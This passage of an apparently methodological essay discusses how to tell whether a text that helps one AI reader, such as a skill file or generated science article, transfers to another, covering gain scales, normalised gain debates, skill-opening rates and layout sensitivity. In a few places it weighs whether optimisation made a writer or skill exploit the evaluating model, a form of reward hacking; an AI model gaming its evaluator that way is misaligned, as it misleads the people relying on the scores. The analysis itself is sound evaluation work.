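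None of the three measures is right for every text, and an investigator rarely knows which one suits a given text. Percentage points suit a text that answers a fixed set of questions neither reader could answer before, because both readers then gain the same number of correct answers. Normalised gain suits a text that corrects the same share of each reader's errors. Log-odds suit a text that adds the same amount to each reader's ability, if ability and difficulty combine in the way many statistical models of tests assume.

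### A significant gain for one reader only

The gain was statistically significant for A and not for B, but this doesn't show that the text works only for A. B's 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 13, so the result is compatible with no effect and also with a gain twice the size of the one observed.

Even if both estimates are sound, the two verdicts don't show that the readers differ. The 5% threshold is arbitrary, but Gelman and Stern (2006) make a stronger point in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*: even results with very different significance levels may not differ significantly from each other. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would consider the first very strong evidence and ignore the second. The z-scores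 are 2.8 and 1.3. If they come from identical experiments, the difference of 1.5 has a standard error of 1.4, so it could easily be due to chance.

The same thing can happen with A and B. If the text had raised A only from 40% to 51%, A's gain would still have been significant, with a z-score of 2.2, and B's gain would still not have been significant. But the difference between the gains would have been 5 points, with a z-score of 0.8, which is not significant. The investigator therefore has to test the difference itself, as in the calculation above.

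### Differences that disappear when the scale changes

Testing the difference doesn't settle which scale to use, because the result depends on the scale. In statistical terms, the text and the reader interact if the text's effect depends on who reads it. This interaction is significant in percentage points but not in log-odds.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained the problem with an example from memory research. Experimenters measure how often people answer correctly to learn about the quality of the information in memory. They usually know only that better information produces more correct answers, not the exact relationship. Loftus imagined an experiment in which correct answers declined faster in condition A than in condition B, then drew four possible curves linking memory quality to correct answers. With two of the curves, memory quality also declined faster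 in A. With the third it declined equally fast in both, and with the fourth it declined more slowly in A.

In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an everyday example that they credit to Loftus. On a 100 km drive, going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

An interaction is removable if some change of scale that preserves the order of scores makes it disappear. The interaction in the main example is removable because A's scores range from 40% to 60% and B's from 80% to 86%. These ranges don't overlap, so stretching the upper part of the scale can make the two gains equal.

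If a text helps one reader and hurts another, changing the scale cannot remove that reversal. For example, if the text raises A's score from 40% to 60% and lowers B's from 80% to 68%, A improves and B gets worse on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. B's loss must still be larger than chance would explain. With 200 answers per condition, a fall from 80% to 68% has a z-score of about 2.8, but a fall from 80% to 79% would be indistinguishable from noise. Even a real reversal may be due to redundant content rather than exploitation.

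Changing the scale also can't remove the interaction if A overtakes B. If A rises from 40% to 90% while B rises from 80% to 86%, A's gain covers all of B's and more, so it is larger on every scale.

Comparing two readers with and without a text produces three effects: the text's average effect, the average difference between the readers, and the interaction, which is half the difference between their gains. According to *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014), the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the main example, the text's average effect is 13 points, the average difference between the readers is 33, and the interaction is 7, so the interaction is uninterpretable. In the example where B falls to 68%, the interaction is 16 points and the text's average effect is only 4, so the average effect is uninterpretable instead.

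A typical failed transfer lies between these cases, since the text helps A and seems to do nothing for B. Loftus considered this kind of interaction interpretable, because a gain of exactly zero is zero on every scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues call it borderline, because it's hard to show experimentally that an effect is exactly zero. They add that tests have very little power to detect small differences when performance is near the ceiling or at chance. A failed transfer to a reader near its ceiling is therefore particularly poor evidence that a text works for one reader and not another.

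Researchers often overlook this. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions of this two-by-two kind in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, and judged only four nonremovable. When they gave examples to 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, only four recognized that the removable interaction depended on the scale.

### Normalised gain and its critics

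Hake introduced normalised gain to compare physics courses whose students started with different amounts of knowledge. For a class, the formula is

g = (average after − average before) / (maximum − average before)

Hake collected test results from 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students. The 14 traditional courses had an average normalised gain of 0.23, and the 48 courses that made substantial use of discussion and hands-on activities averaged 0.48. Across all the courses, the average pretest score had a correlation of only 0.02 with normalised gain but −0.49 with raw gain, as one would expect if classes that start higher have less room to improve. Hake therefore proposed normalised gain as a rough way to compare the effectiveness of courses whose classes start at very different levels.

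Normalised gain is also useful on multiple-choice tests because guessing shrinks expected gain and expected headroom by the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged. On a four-choice test, both shrink by a quarter if the reader guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, so a 20-point increase in knowledge raises its expected score by only 15 points.

But the result depends on the maximum used. If the true maximum in the example is 90% because a tenth of the items are faulty, A gained 20 of 50 possible points and B gained 6 of 10. Their normalised gains become 0.40 and 0.60, so B now appears to have benefited more.

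The measure is also imprecise near the ceiling, where a small error in the score is a large share of the headroom. With a maximum of 100%, the standard error is about 0.07 for A's normalised gain and 0.16 for B's. B's true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.6, so the similarity between 0.33 and 0.30 is weak evidence that the text helped both readers equally.

Physics education researchers have argued mainly about whether normalised gain removes the influence of the starting score. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains on concept inventories*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) studied 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses. Normalised gain correlated with the average pretest score at 0.43, while Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of the scores, correlated with it at −0.11, which was not significant.

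The choice between normalised gain and Cohen's d also affected conclusions about equity. Men usually had higher pretest scores in these courses. Normalised gain showed a larger benefit for men in 33 of 43 courses, and Cohen's d in 22. Nissen and colleagues concluded that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups with high pretest scores.

In *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, Coletta and Steinert (2020) replied that the apparent bias came from leaving out another variable. Scientific reasoning ability and SAT scores correlate strongly with normalised gain, so a class with stronger students may learn more from the same teaching. They analysed five examples and found no bias from pretest scores.

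Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024) defended the measure on different grounds in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used to analyze concept inventories*. They showed that errors in measuring students' knowledge can make individual normalised gains correlate with pretest scores, even if students' true learning rates don't depend on where they start. This regression to the mean makes normalised gain fall as pretest scores rise, so it doesn't explain the positive correlation that Nissen and colleagues found.

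The relationship goes the other way in some data. Zu (2026), in *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum*, analysed scores from 135 students on a test about electric circuits. In all three comparisons, normalised gain fell as the initial score rose. Zu modelled the later score as a straight-line function of the initial score. In this model, normalised gain is constant only if the slope equals the average headroom after the change divided by the average headroom before it. If the slope is steeper, students who start higher have larger normalised gains; if it is shallower, they have smaller ones. The three slopes were between 0.29 and 0.52, well below the 0.88 to 0.95 needed for constant normalised gain.

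This suggests that normalised gain has no fixed bias for or against high scorers. The direction of any bias depends on how scores before and after are related in a particular group. For the second-reader test, Coletta and Steinert's point about ability is probably the most important part of the dispute. A strong reader may use a text better than a weak one, or the strong reader's remaining errors may be on items too hard for the text to fix. Two readers can therefore have different normalised gains from a text that exploits neither.

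The method of averaging can also change the result. Suppose a reader's score falls from 90% to 80% on one topic and rises from 40% to 70% on another. The normalised gains are −1 and 0.5, which average to −0.25. But the average score rose from 65% to 75%, which gives a normalised gain of 0.29. Averaging the two gains gives the loss near the ceiling so much weight that an overall improvement looks like harm. *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016) reports that researchers use both methods and often don't state which, so an investigator comparing published results should check which method each one used.

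### KnowledgeGain

The outcome of a recent experiment on science news depended on the choice of scale. In *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) score an article by how much its readers learn. Readers answer six questions about a piece of research, read the article, and then answer the same questions without looking back at it. KnowledgeGain is the increase in the share of correct answers. They also calculate normalised gain, because ceiling effects can distort the raw increase.

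Each question has an "I do not know" option. Choosing it counts as a wrong answer, but the researchers record it separately so they can tell whether an article filled a gap in someone's knowledge or corrected a false belief. Lucky guesses before reading would make a reader's headroom look smaller than it is, and the option should also reduce those.

In the first study, 30 undergraduates in science and engineering fields read texts on 30 topics. Each topic had a news article, a paper abstract, and a social media post or thread. Scores started at about 21% in every format and rose by an average of 58.6 points after news articles, 54.0 after abstracts and 26.7 after social media posts. The gains from news articles and abstracts didn't differ significantly, but both were significantly larger than the gain from posts. Because the starting scores were nearly equal, the ranking is the same whether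 gains are measured in raw points, log-odds or normalised gain.

Testing every article on people would have been too expensive, so Soós and colleagues built a simulated reader from a language model. When the model simply answered the questions, it got 91.6% right and never chose "I do not know". People got 35.2% right and chose that option 24.1% of the time. The model had little room to improve, and its gains were almost uncorrelated with people's (−0.06).

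Asking the model to play different kinds of student lowered its accuracy only to 90.2%. Accuracy fell to 77.6% when the model had to answer from a short summary of what a reader might remember, and to 52.9% with the "I do not know" option. In the next version, the model assigned a probability to each answer and the system drew one from those probabilities, which lowered accuracy to 38.2%, close to the human figure. But the correlation with human gains was only 0.26, so a simulated reader can match people's average score and still be poor at predicting which texts will help them.

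The researchers then used the simulated reader to select training articles for a small language model that writes science news. The simulated reader is the first reader here, and people are the second readers. On new topics, the trained writer's articles gave the simulated reader a normalised gain of 0.378, compared with 0.330 for articles from a strong rival system (p = 0.040). The final experiment tested whether people also learned more from the trained writer's articles, using 20 topics and 640 pairings of a participant with an article.

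| Measure in people | Rival system | Trained writer | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct before reading | 0.410 | 0.424 | 0.014 | not given |
| Share correct after reading | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| Raw gain | 0.446 | 0.457 | 0.011 | 0.695 |
| Normalised gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | 0.058 | 0.048 |

People learned a lot from both sets of articles. Someone who looked only at normalised gain would say that the trained writer's advantage had transferred, but someone who looked only at raw gain might say that it hadn't, and perhaps that training had taught the writer to exploit the simulated reader.

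The two results are compatible. Both differences favor the trained writer, and a p-value of 0.695 doesn't show that the raw gains are equal. However, the trained writer's readers were 1.4 points ahead before reading, which accounts for more than half of their 2.6-point lead afterwards. The articles can't have caused that initial lead, but it reduces the headroom that normalised gain divides by.

Part of the difference in normalised gain also comes from the averaging method. Dividing the average gains in the table by the average headroom gives about 0.76 for the rival and 0.79 for the trained writer. That difference is about two-thirds of the reported 0.058, which was calculated by averaging individual normalised gains. Individual values are erratic because there are only six questions. A participant who had five right beforehand gets a normalised gain of 1 for getting six right afterwards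 and −1 for getting four.

Participants who had all six right beforehand have no room to improve, so their normalised gain is undefined. Soós and colleagues' statistical model of normalised gain therefore uses 578 of the 640 pairings. It leaves out the other 62, even if an article confused those participants and lowered their scores.

That model gave a smaller p-value, 0.015, for the difference in normalised gain. A separate model of the individual answers compared the gains in log-odds and estimated the trained writer's advantage at 0.17 (standard error 0.13, p = 0.183), so the difference was significant only in normalised gain. The researchers describe normalised gain as a robustness check when they define it, but after the experiment they treat it as their main measure of human learning. That makes the result somewhat less convincing than if they had planned to rely on it.

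The split is modest evidence that the trained writer's articles removed a larger share of people's remaining errors. It doesn't show that people learned more from those articles on every reasonable scale, and it gives no reason to think the writer exploited the simulated reader.

### Avoiding the problem

The choice of scale matters much less if both readers start at the same score. If A and B both start at 40%, whichever scores higher with the text has gained more, whether measured in percentage points, log-odds or normalised gain. An investigator who can choose among several second readers should therefore prefer one whose score without the text is close to the first reader's.

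Christman and colleagues apply the same idea to students. They examined 4,409 pairs of test scores collected over nine years in a university physics course. Neither normalised gain nor Cohen's d removed the fluctuations in results between semesters with stronger and weaker students. They recommend plotting scores after the course against scores before it, to compare students who started at the same level. This approach would suit the KnowledgeGain data because it would also account for the trained writer's head start.

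If no suitable reader is available, harder items can lower the second reader's baseline. The text must be relevant to these items, or it will have no chance to help. The investigator should choose the items using separate no-text runs, to avoid regression to the mean. Both readers should answer the new items, since otherwise a difference in gains could come from the items instead of the readers.

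A weaker second reader also has more room to improve, but it may lack the skill to use the text. Its failure would then be weak evidence of how the text helped the first reader. The best choice is a weaker reader that can solve some of the tasks without help and more of them with good reference material.

The last option is to measure something other than whether the answer is right, such as the probability the reader gives to the correct answer, which many language models can report. If a text raises this from 0.95 to 0.99, the log-odds rise by 1.65, twice as much as A's overall gain in the main example. Surprise in bits is less useful here because it cannot fall below zero, so a reader that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 has only 0.07 bits left to gain.

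For agents, the number of steps or the time taken can show a benefit even after the success rate has reached its ceiling. Investigators should report these measures together with success, because an agent that gives up early also uses few steps. Comparing only the tasks that an agent solved in both conditions avoids this problem, but it leaves out tasks the agent could solve only with the text.

Time and step counts have no ceiling, but they have a floor because every task takes some work. These measures can also produce removable interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that in a standard model of quick decisions, slowing from 300 to 350 milliseconds reflects a much larger change in mental processing than slowing from 600 to 650. Similarly, if a text saves one agent 10 of 100 steps and another 5 of 20, the first agent saves more steps but the second saves a larger proportion.

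## Whether the second reader received the same text in a usable form

The comparisons so far assume that both readers read the same text. But the second reader's software may look for it under a different file name, cut off its end, or leave the reader to decide whether to open it. The text may also arrive in a layout the second reader handles badly, such as JSON (a data format meant for programs) instead of ordinary paragraphs. Or the two readers may work under different conditions. For example, only one may be able to look back at the text while answering.

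These problems are unrelated to why the text helped the first reader. They often show up in records of the test, so it makes sense to rule them out before running more expensive experiments.

### Texts that the reader never opens

At first, an agent usually sees only the name and a short description of each skill, and it opens the full file if it judges the skill relevant. A skill can therefore be in the right folder without affecting the agent.

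In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured how often models open the skills relevant to a task. They gave three open-weight models 82 tasks, along with the skills meant for each task, then added irrelevant skills. With no irrelevant skills, the models opened 73.6% of the relevant ones. With 1,000 added, they opened only 27.4%, and in about half of the runs they opened no skill at all.

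The measured benefit of the same relevant skills shrank when they were mixed with 1,000 others. Without skills, the models solved an average of 29.2% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. The relevant skills raised this to 51.6% when provided alone, but only to 38.6% when mixed with the others, so the gain fell from 22.4 points to 9.4. For one model, MiniMax M2.5, it fell from 18.3 points to 2.5, and a gain that small would look like a failed transfer.

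The models could still recognize most of the relevant skills. When the researchers asked them to choose skills from the full list without doing the task, the models chose 73.9% of the relevant ones. On ten tasks, the researchers also replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length. The share of relevant skills that the agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, which suggests that the distracting descriptions matter more than the length of the list.

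A good score doesn't prove that the reader opened the text. On a set of 37 tasks, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills cut the share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%.

### The same skills in different agent software

The program that runs an agent determines how the model finds its files and which tools it can use. In *SkillsBench*, the source of those 82 tasks, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and program on 87 tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. On average, skills raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Three of the models ran in both their maker's program and OpenHands, an open-source alternative.

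| Model | Program | Success without skills | Success with skills | Gain in points | Runs in which the agent opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 74.3% |
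| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 92.0% |

All three models gained more in their maker's program, by 3.9 to 7.1 points. This is suggestive but not conclusive. Each success rate comes from 261 runs, so if the runs are independent, the difference between two gains has a standard error of about 6 points. Even the average of the three differences, 5.6 points, has a z-score of only about 1.6.

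Gemini may have gained less in OpenHands because it did not always open the skills. When it opened one, it solved the task 68.7% of the time. The published totals imply that it solved the task in about 34% of the other runs, which matches its score without skills. Part of that difference may be because Gemini opens skills more often on tasks it can solve.

The same explanation doesn't work for Claude Opus 4.7, which opened skills slightly more often in OpenHands than in Claude Code. When it opened them, it solved 54.7% of the tasks in OpenHands and 63.9% in Claude Code. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) points out that after opening a skill file, the agent must still decide whether the skill applies, which parts to follow and when to abandon it.

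Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. Later runs with only those skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below runs with none. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the agents wrote badly, because in 10 of 12 runs that the researchers examined in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the new files. Unread files should not change the score, so other problems must have contributed to the drop. On one Claude Code task, for instance, the agent was still writing the skill when the run ended.

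### How much layout matters

Layout can change a score even when the words stay the same. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on 53 tasks, using ten randomly chosen layouts for each. The layouts differed only in details such as colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and the numbering of options. The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

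The models also disagreed about which of two layouts for the same task was better. Pairs of models agreed only 56% to 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A layout that happens to suit the first reader is therefore close to a random choice for the second.

Part of this early effect came from the scoring. In the example with the colons, Sclar and colleagues counted the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. When they instead checked what the model wrote, the version with colons did better, by 61.2% to 33.2%.

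Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, investigated the scoring problem by testing seven models with 12 prompt templates that varied in wording as well as layout. On one multiple-choice test, Gemma 2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Some real sensitivity remained, since human checkers found that for 27% of the questions they sampled, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others.

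More recent models show smaller effects in some settings. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) asked 11 models to write database queries after searching a description of the database in YAML, Markdown, JSON or a compact custom format. Average accuracy across these formats ranged only from 72.3% to 75.4%, and the differences were not significant.

Individual models varied more. For five of the six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the gap between the best and worst layouts was 1.6 to 5.4 points. For the sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 12.2, and for the five open-weight models it was 9.8 to 20.1. YAML worked best for five models, Markdown for four and JSON for two. McMillan ran each test only once, and even four equally good layouts would show some gap by chance, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance alone.

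The effect of layout can also depend on the text's length. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models the same invented facts as Markdown, plain text, prose or tables. With texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, the models answered 98% to 100% of the recall questions correctly in every layout. Scores differed more between layouts as texts approached a model's practical limit. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38% right from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other layouts. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, at 87%, and worst with Markdown and prose, at 67%.

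The effect therefore seems to have shrunk for strong models reading fairly short texts. The change is smaller than the 76-point figure might suggest, because the typical gap was already only 7.5 points. The comparison is also rough, since the studies used different tasks and Sclar and colleagues tried more layouts, which tends to widen the gap.

Weaker models need particular care. In *dQwen3.5* (2026), changing only the markers that set off code in a prompt raised small models' scores by up to 6.2 points, while larger models' scores generally changed less. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also reports sharp differences among four models, even when prompts were padded to a fixed length.

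A text may also specify the format of the answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that requesting formats such as JSON reduced open-weight models' accuracy, while most recent closed models lost little or none. A prompt that demands JSON could therefore fail to help a second reader even if the rest is useful.

### Different ways of supplying the text

McMillan also compared placing a whole database description in the prompt with leaving the same description in files for the model to search. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 70.9% with the description in the prompt and 48.9% with files. GPT-5 mini did 7.7 points better with files.

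A text's position in the input can also matter. Eliav gave models 160 rules to follow at once, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. When the rules were in the user's message, the share followed was 6.6 percentage points higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.7 points lower for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents* tested the delivery of context files on real software tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent tried every task three times under each of three conditions: with no context file, with the whole file in its prompt, and with a set of topic files it could open when it chose. This produced 288 scored runs.

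| Agent | No context | Whole file in the prompt | Topic files on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The study estimates that any difference between conditions is below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. These bounds are loose, because in the study's own simulations a test of this size missed even a 30-point effect about 43% of the time. The near misses came mostly from programming mistakes, not missing facts about the project. The files may therefore have been little help however they were delivered, so this is a weak test of whether delivery matters.

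Claude Code's behavior changed more clearly on one project, whose context file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without context, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt and 1.67 times with the on-demand version. Both versions had the same content for this project, so the difference between 2.44 and 1.67, if real, comes from how the content was delivered. But the paired comparison of runs with and without context covers only four tasks (p = 0.25), and the result is reported as exploratory. For the other two projects, the on-demand files were roughly 10 and 18 times as long as the context file, so any difference between the two versions could come from content.

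The agents also received the context file in different places, Claude Code in its system prompt and Codex at the start of the user's message. If only one agent had gained from the file, the placement could have been the reason.

### Checking that the text arrived

The investigator should start with a log of the exact input that each reader received in the real runs, down to the last line. For an agent, the log should also show whether it opened the file. If the agent often failed to open it, the investigator can repeat the test with the text directly in the prompt. This is better than comparing the runs in which the agent opened the file with those in which it didn't, because the two groups may contain different tasks.

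The log can also show that a change of layout caused a cut-off. Eliav's tables used 37% more tokens than the plain-text version of the same facts, so they would reach a length limit sooner. For chat models, the log should include the chat template, the markers that separate the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies. If someone copies a text along with one model's markers, another model may treat them as stray symbols.

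The next check is to ask the reader to restate the text in a separate session, using the same software and layout. Omissions in the restatement suggest that the text was incomplete, and false claims suggest that the reader misunderstood it. Even a reader that restates the text well may not use it while working. In Liu and colleagues' study, models could pick out most of the relevant skills when asked, but often failed to open them during the task.

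A reader may also produce a plausible summary from a title and a few sentences. The investigator should therefore ask questions that can be answered only from the text, such as Eliav's questions about invented names, which a reader had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing. If the text has no such details, the investigator can add some to a test copy. In the library note, these might be invented shelf numbers near the beginning, in the middle and at the end. A reader that can give the first two numbers but not the third probably didn't receive the whole note.

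If the reader has the whole text and understands it, the investigator can present the same words in the reader's usual layout. In Eliav's materials, the plain-text version changes only the layout, by removing the symbols from the Markdown version. The prose version also changes the wording, because it puts the same facts into new sentences.

Both readers should then receive both layouts. Suppose the library note has a Markdown version and a plain-text version with identical words, and each reader answers 200 questions about each version.

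| Reader | No note | Markdown | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 56% |
| B | 40% | 42% | 57% |

With plain text, A gains 16 points and B gains 17. With Markdown, A gains 20 and B gains only 2, so testing Markdown alone would make it look as if the benefit failed to transfer. B's 15-point difference between layouts is unlikely to be due to chance (z ≈ 3). An investigator who tries many layouts and keeps B's best should measure the gain on new questions.

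With human readers, the investigator should match the length and vocabulary of the two versions and allow enough reading time. At 200 words a minute, a 2,000-word text takes ten minutes to read, so people given five minutes would read only half of it. If people need simpler vocabulary, the investigator should also test the model with the simpler version. If the text stays in the model's context while it answers, people should be able to look back at the text too.

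### Changing layout before wording

If B gains from the same words in a new layout, the original layout was at least part of the problem, and B's earlier failure is no reason to suspect exploitation. If B received and understood the text but gains nothing from it in any reasonable layout, the investigator has to look for another explanation.

The effect of a rewrite is much harder to interpret when it changes wording as well as layout. Suppose an editor turns a strange, tightly compressed prompt into tidy paragraphs, and B then gains 15 points. The original may have contained useful information that B couldn't extract. Or it may have contained nothing useful and worked on A only through a quirk, and the editor added the information while trying to make sense of it. B's gain fits both explanations, so the investigator should change only the layout at first and test rewording later.

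If the first reader, A, gains 20 points from the Markdown version and nothing from the plain one, its gain depends on the layout, but it may also depend on the content. A placebo text in the same Markdown layout would show whether the layout alone can produce the gain.

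## Texts fitted to the first reader's strengths or weaknesses

A text is fitted to its first reader when it helps with a problem that the first reader has and the second doesn't. The second reader may then gain nothing, even if that reader receives the whole text, doesn't already know what it says and has plenty of room to improve.

Suppose reader A gets due dates wrong because it counts the day of borrowing as day one. Someone adds a line to the library note telling readers to start counting on the following day, and A's answers improve. A second reader, who knows just as little about the library but counts days correctly, learns the loan period from the note and gets nothing from the new line, even though the line is ordinary advice.

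Language models have needs of this kind too. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted instructions for a simulated online shop to four sizes of the model Qwen3. A stronger model rewrote the instructions for each one based on its failures. Choosing a product's colour was a recurring difficulty, and the four models ended up with quite different advice on it.

| Reader | Usual mistake | Advice it received |
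|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Guesses at a similar colour | Accept only an exact match, otherwise leave the product |
| Qwen3-8B | Gives up on products too easily and scores nothing | If there is no exact match, buy the closest colour for partial credit |
| Qwen3-14B | Wastes steps deliberating over unsuitable products | Leave at once if there is no exact match |
| Qwen3-32B | Mishandles coded names such as "d01green" | Accept an option whose name contains the colour |

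Each piece of advice makes sense for its reader. But giving the 4B model the advice meant for the 8B model would encourage the mistake that the 4B model already makes.

### One model's skills and five readers

*WikiSkill* has the most informative data on how fitted texts work for other readers. A model attempts practice tasks, and agents study the records, note what works and what fails, and propose changes to a skill. A change is kept only if it raises the model's score on a small set of validation tasks. That model is the first reader, and because the process selects for its score, the skill could in principle exploit it.

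The researchers put the full text of the finished skills in the system prompts of five models, so no model could fail to open them. They repeated the entire process three times and averaged the test scores. These are the results on ALFWorld's household tasks for skills developed with Qwen-3.5-4B. Normalised gain is calculated with 100% as the maximum score.

| Reader | Without the skill | With the skill | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
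|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B (first reader) | 24.4% | 53.7% | 29.3 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 34.7% | 69.2% | 34.5 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 52.8% | 72.1% | 19.3 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.4% | 66.9% | 16.5 | 0.33 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 85.9% | 87.3% | 1.4 | 0.10 |

Gemini failed only about 19 of the 134 tasks without the skill, so its raw gain was bound to be small. But its normalised gain was also much lower than the other four readers'. The skill repaired about two of Gemini's failures, and would have repaired about eight if it had removed the same share as it did on average for the other four.

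The gap of six tasks could be chance. If each score comes from 402 independent attempts (134 tasks, three times), Gemini's gain has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.3 to a gain of 6.1. Repairing eight tasks would be a gain of 5.8 points, just inside that range. Repeated attempts at the same tasks aren't fully independent, which makes the estimate less certain, although comparing the two conditions on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty. A skill developed with Qwen-3.6-27B also raised Gemini by only 0.9 points, which makes bad luck slightly less likely, but both comparisons share one baseline.

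A true ceiling below 100% is a weaker explanation. Gemini's ceiling would have to be about 89% for the skill to have removed a typical share of its avoidable failures, and other strong models can score higher. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, raised GPT-5.5 from 83.6% to 95.5% on an ALFWorld test of the same size, and *WikiSkill* reports matching its task splits to *SkillOpt*'s. Gemini could still have a lower ceiling than GPT-5.5.

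The explanation I'd bet on is unavailable to anyone who looks only at scores: Gemini may already do most of what the skill advises.

 

In the study's example, a skill developed with Qwen-3.6-27B tells the agent never to return an item to the place it came from. The rule exists because the agent kept picking objects up, examining them and putting them back. An agent that never gets stuck in that loop doesn't need the rule.

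Normalised gain divides a reader's improvement by its original number of failures, so it corrects for how many failures a reader has but not for what causes them. Suppose agent A fails 60 of 100 tasks, 40 of them because of loops, and agent B fails 30, only five because of loops. A rule that rescues half of the looping runs gives A 20 more successes and B two or three. The normalised gains are about 0.33 and 0.08, although the rule rescues the same share of each agent's looping runs.

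Some evidence suggests that Gemini had little need for such a skill. It solved all 18 validation tasks without one, so the process stopped before writing a skill for it. A model with a true success rate of 85.9% would solve all 18 only about 6% of the time, so those tasks may have been easier than the test tasks. Huang and colleagues found something similar with a related model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, which started at 87.6% on ALFWorld. Five skills drawn from its own runs changed its score by between −1.2 and +0.8 points.

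Exploitation poorly explains the ALFWorld results as a whole, whatever the reason for Gemini's small gain. Three other second readers gained at least 16 points, so they would have to share any quirk behind the first reader's gain.

### The same source, with opposite results

The spreadsheet skills developed with Qwen-3.5-4B did far worse with other readers, while the mathematics skills did very well. The table shows success rates in percent.

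| Reader | Spreadsheets, no skill | Spreadsheets, with skill | Mathematics, no skill | Mathematics, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B (first reader) | 14.6 | 21.1 | 29.1 | 49.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 28.2 | 61.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | 33.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 33.0 | 67.5 |

On spreadsheets, Gemini's score fell 32.4 points, from 50.5% to an average of 18.1% across three skills. With 280 test tasks, that is too large a drop to plausibly be chance. At least two of the three skills must have lowered the score, because two scores of 50.5% or higher would have put the average above 18.1%. Gemini also had a lot of room to improve on these tasks, since skills developed with Gemini itself raised its score to 76.6%.

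The researchers' error analysis gives two reasons for the loss. The skills contained low-level workarounds, such as single-line Python commands and rules for converting text, which helped the small model avoid errors when running its code but kept Gemini from writing scripts that did the whole job. The skills also split the work into many small diagnostic steps, and the extra tool calls could use up Gemini's interaction budget before it finished.

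This account of a fitted text is plausible, but it comes from reading records of the runs. An experiment could test it by giving Gemini a larger budget, or by deleting the workarounds from the skill and changing nothing else. If the account is right, the larger budget should recover some of the lost points, and deleting the workarounds should recover more.

The effect of the spreadsheet skills in the table gets steadily worse as the reader's starting score rises, which seems to support the account. But the two readers that the skills had the worst effect on are also the two from outside the Qwen family, so a quirk shared by related models could produce the same order. A strong Qwen model that lost as much as Gemini, or a weak model from another family that gained, would help separate the two explanations.

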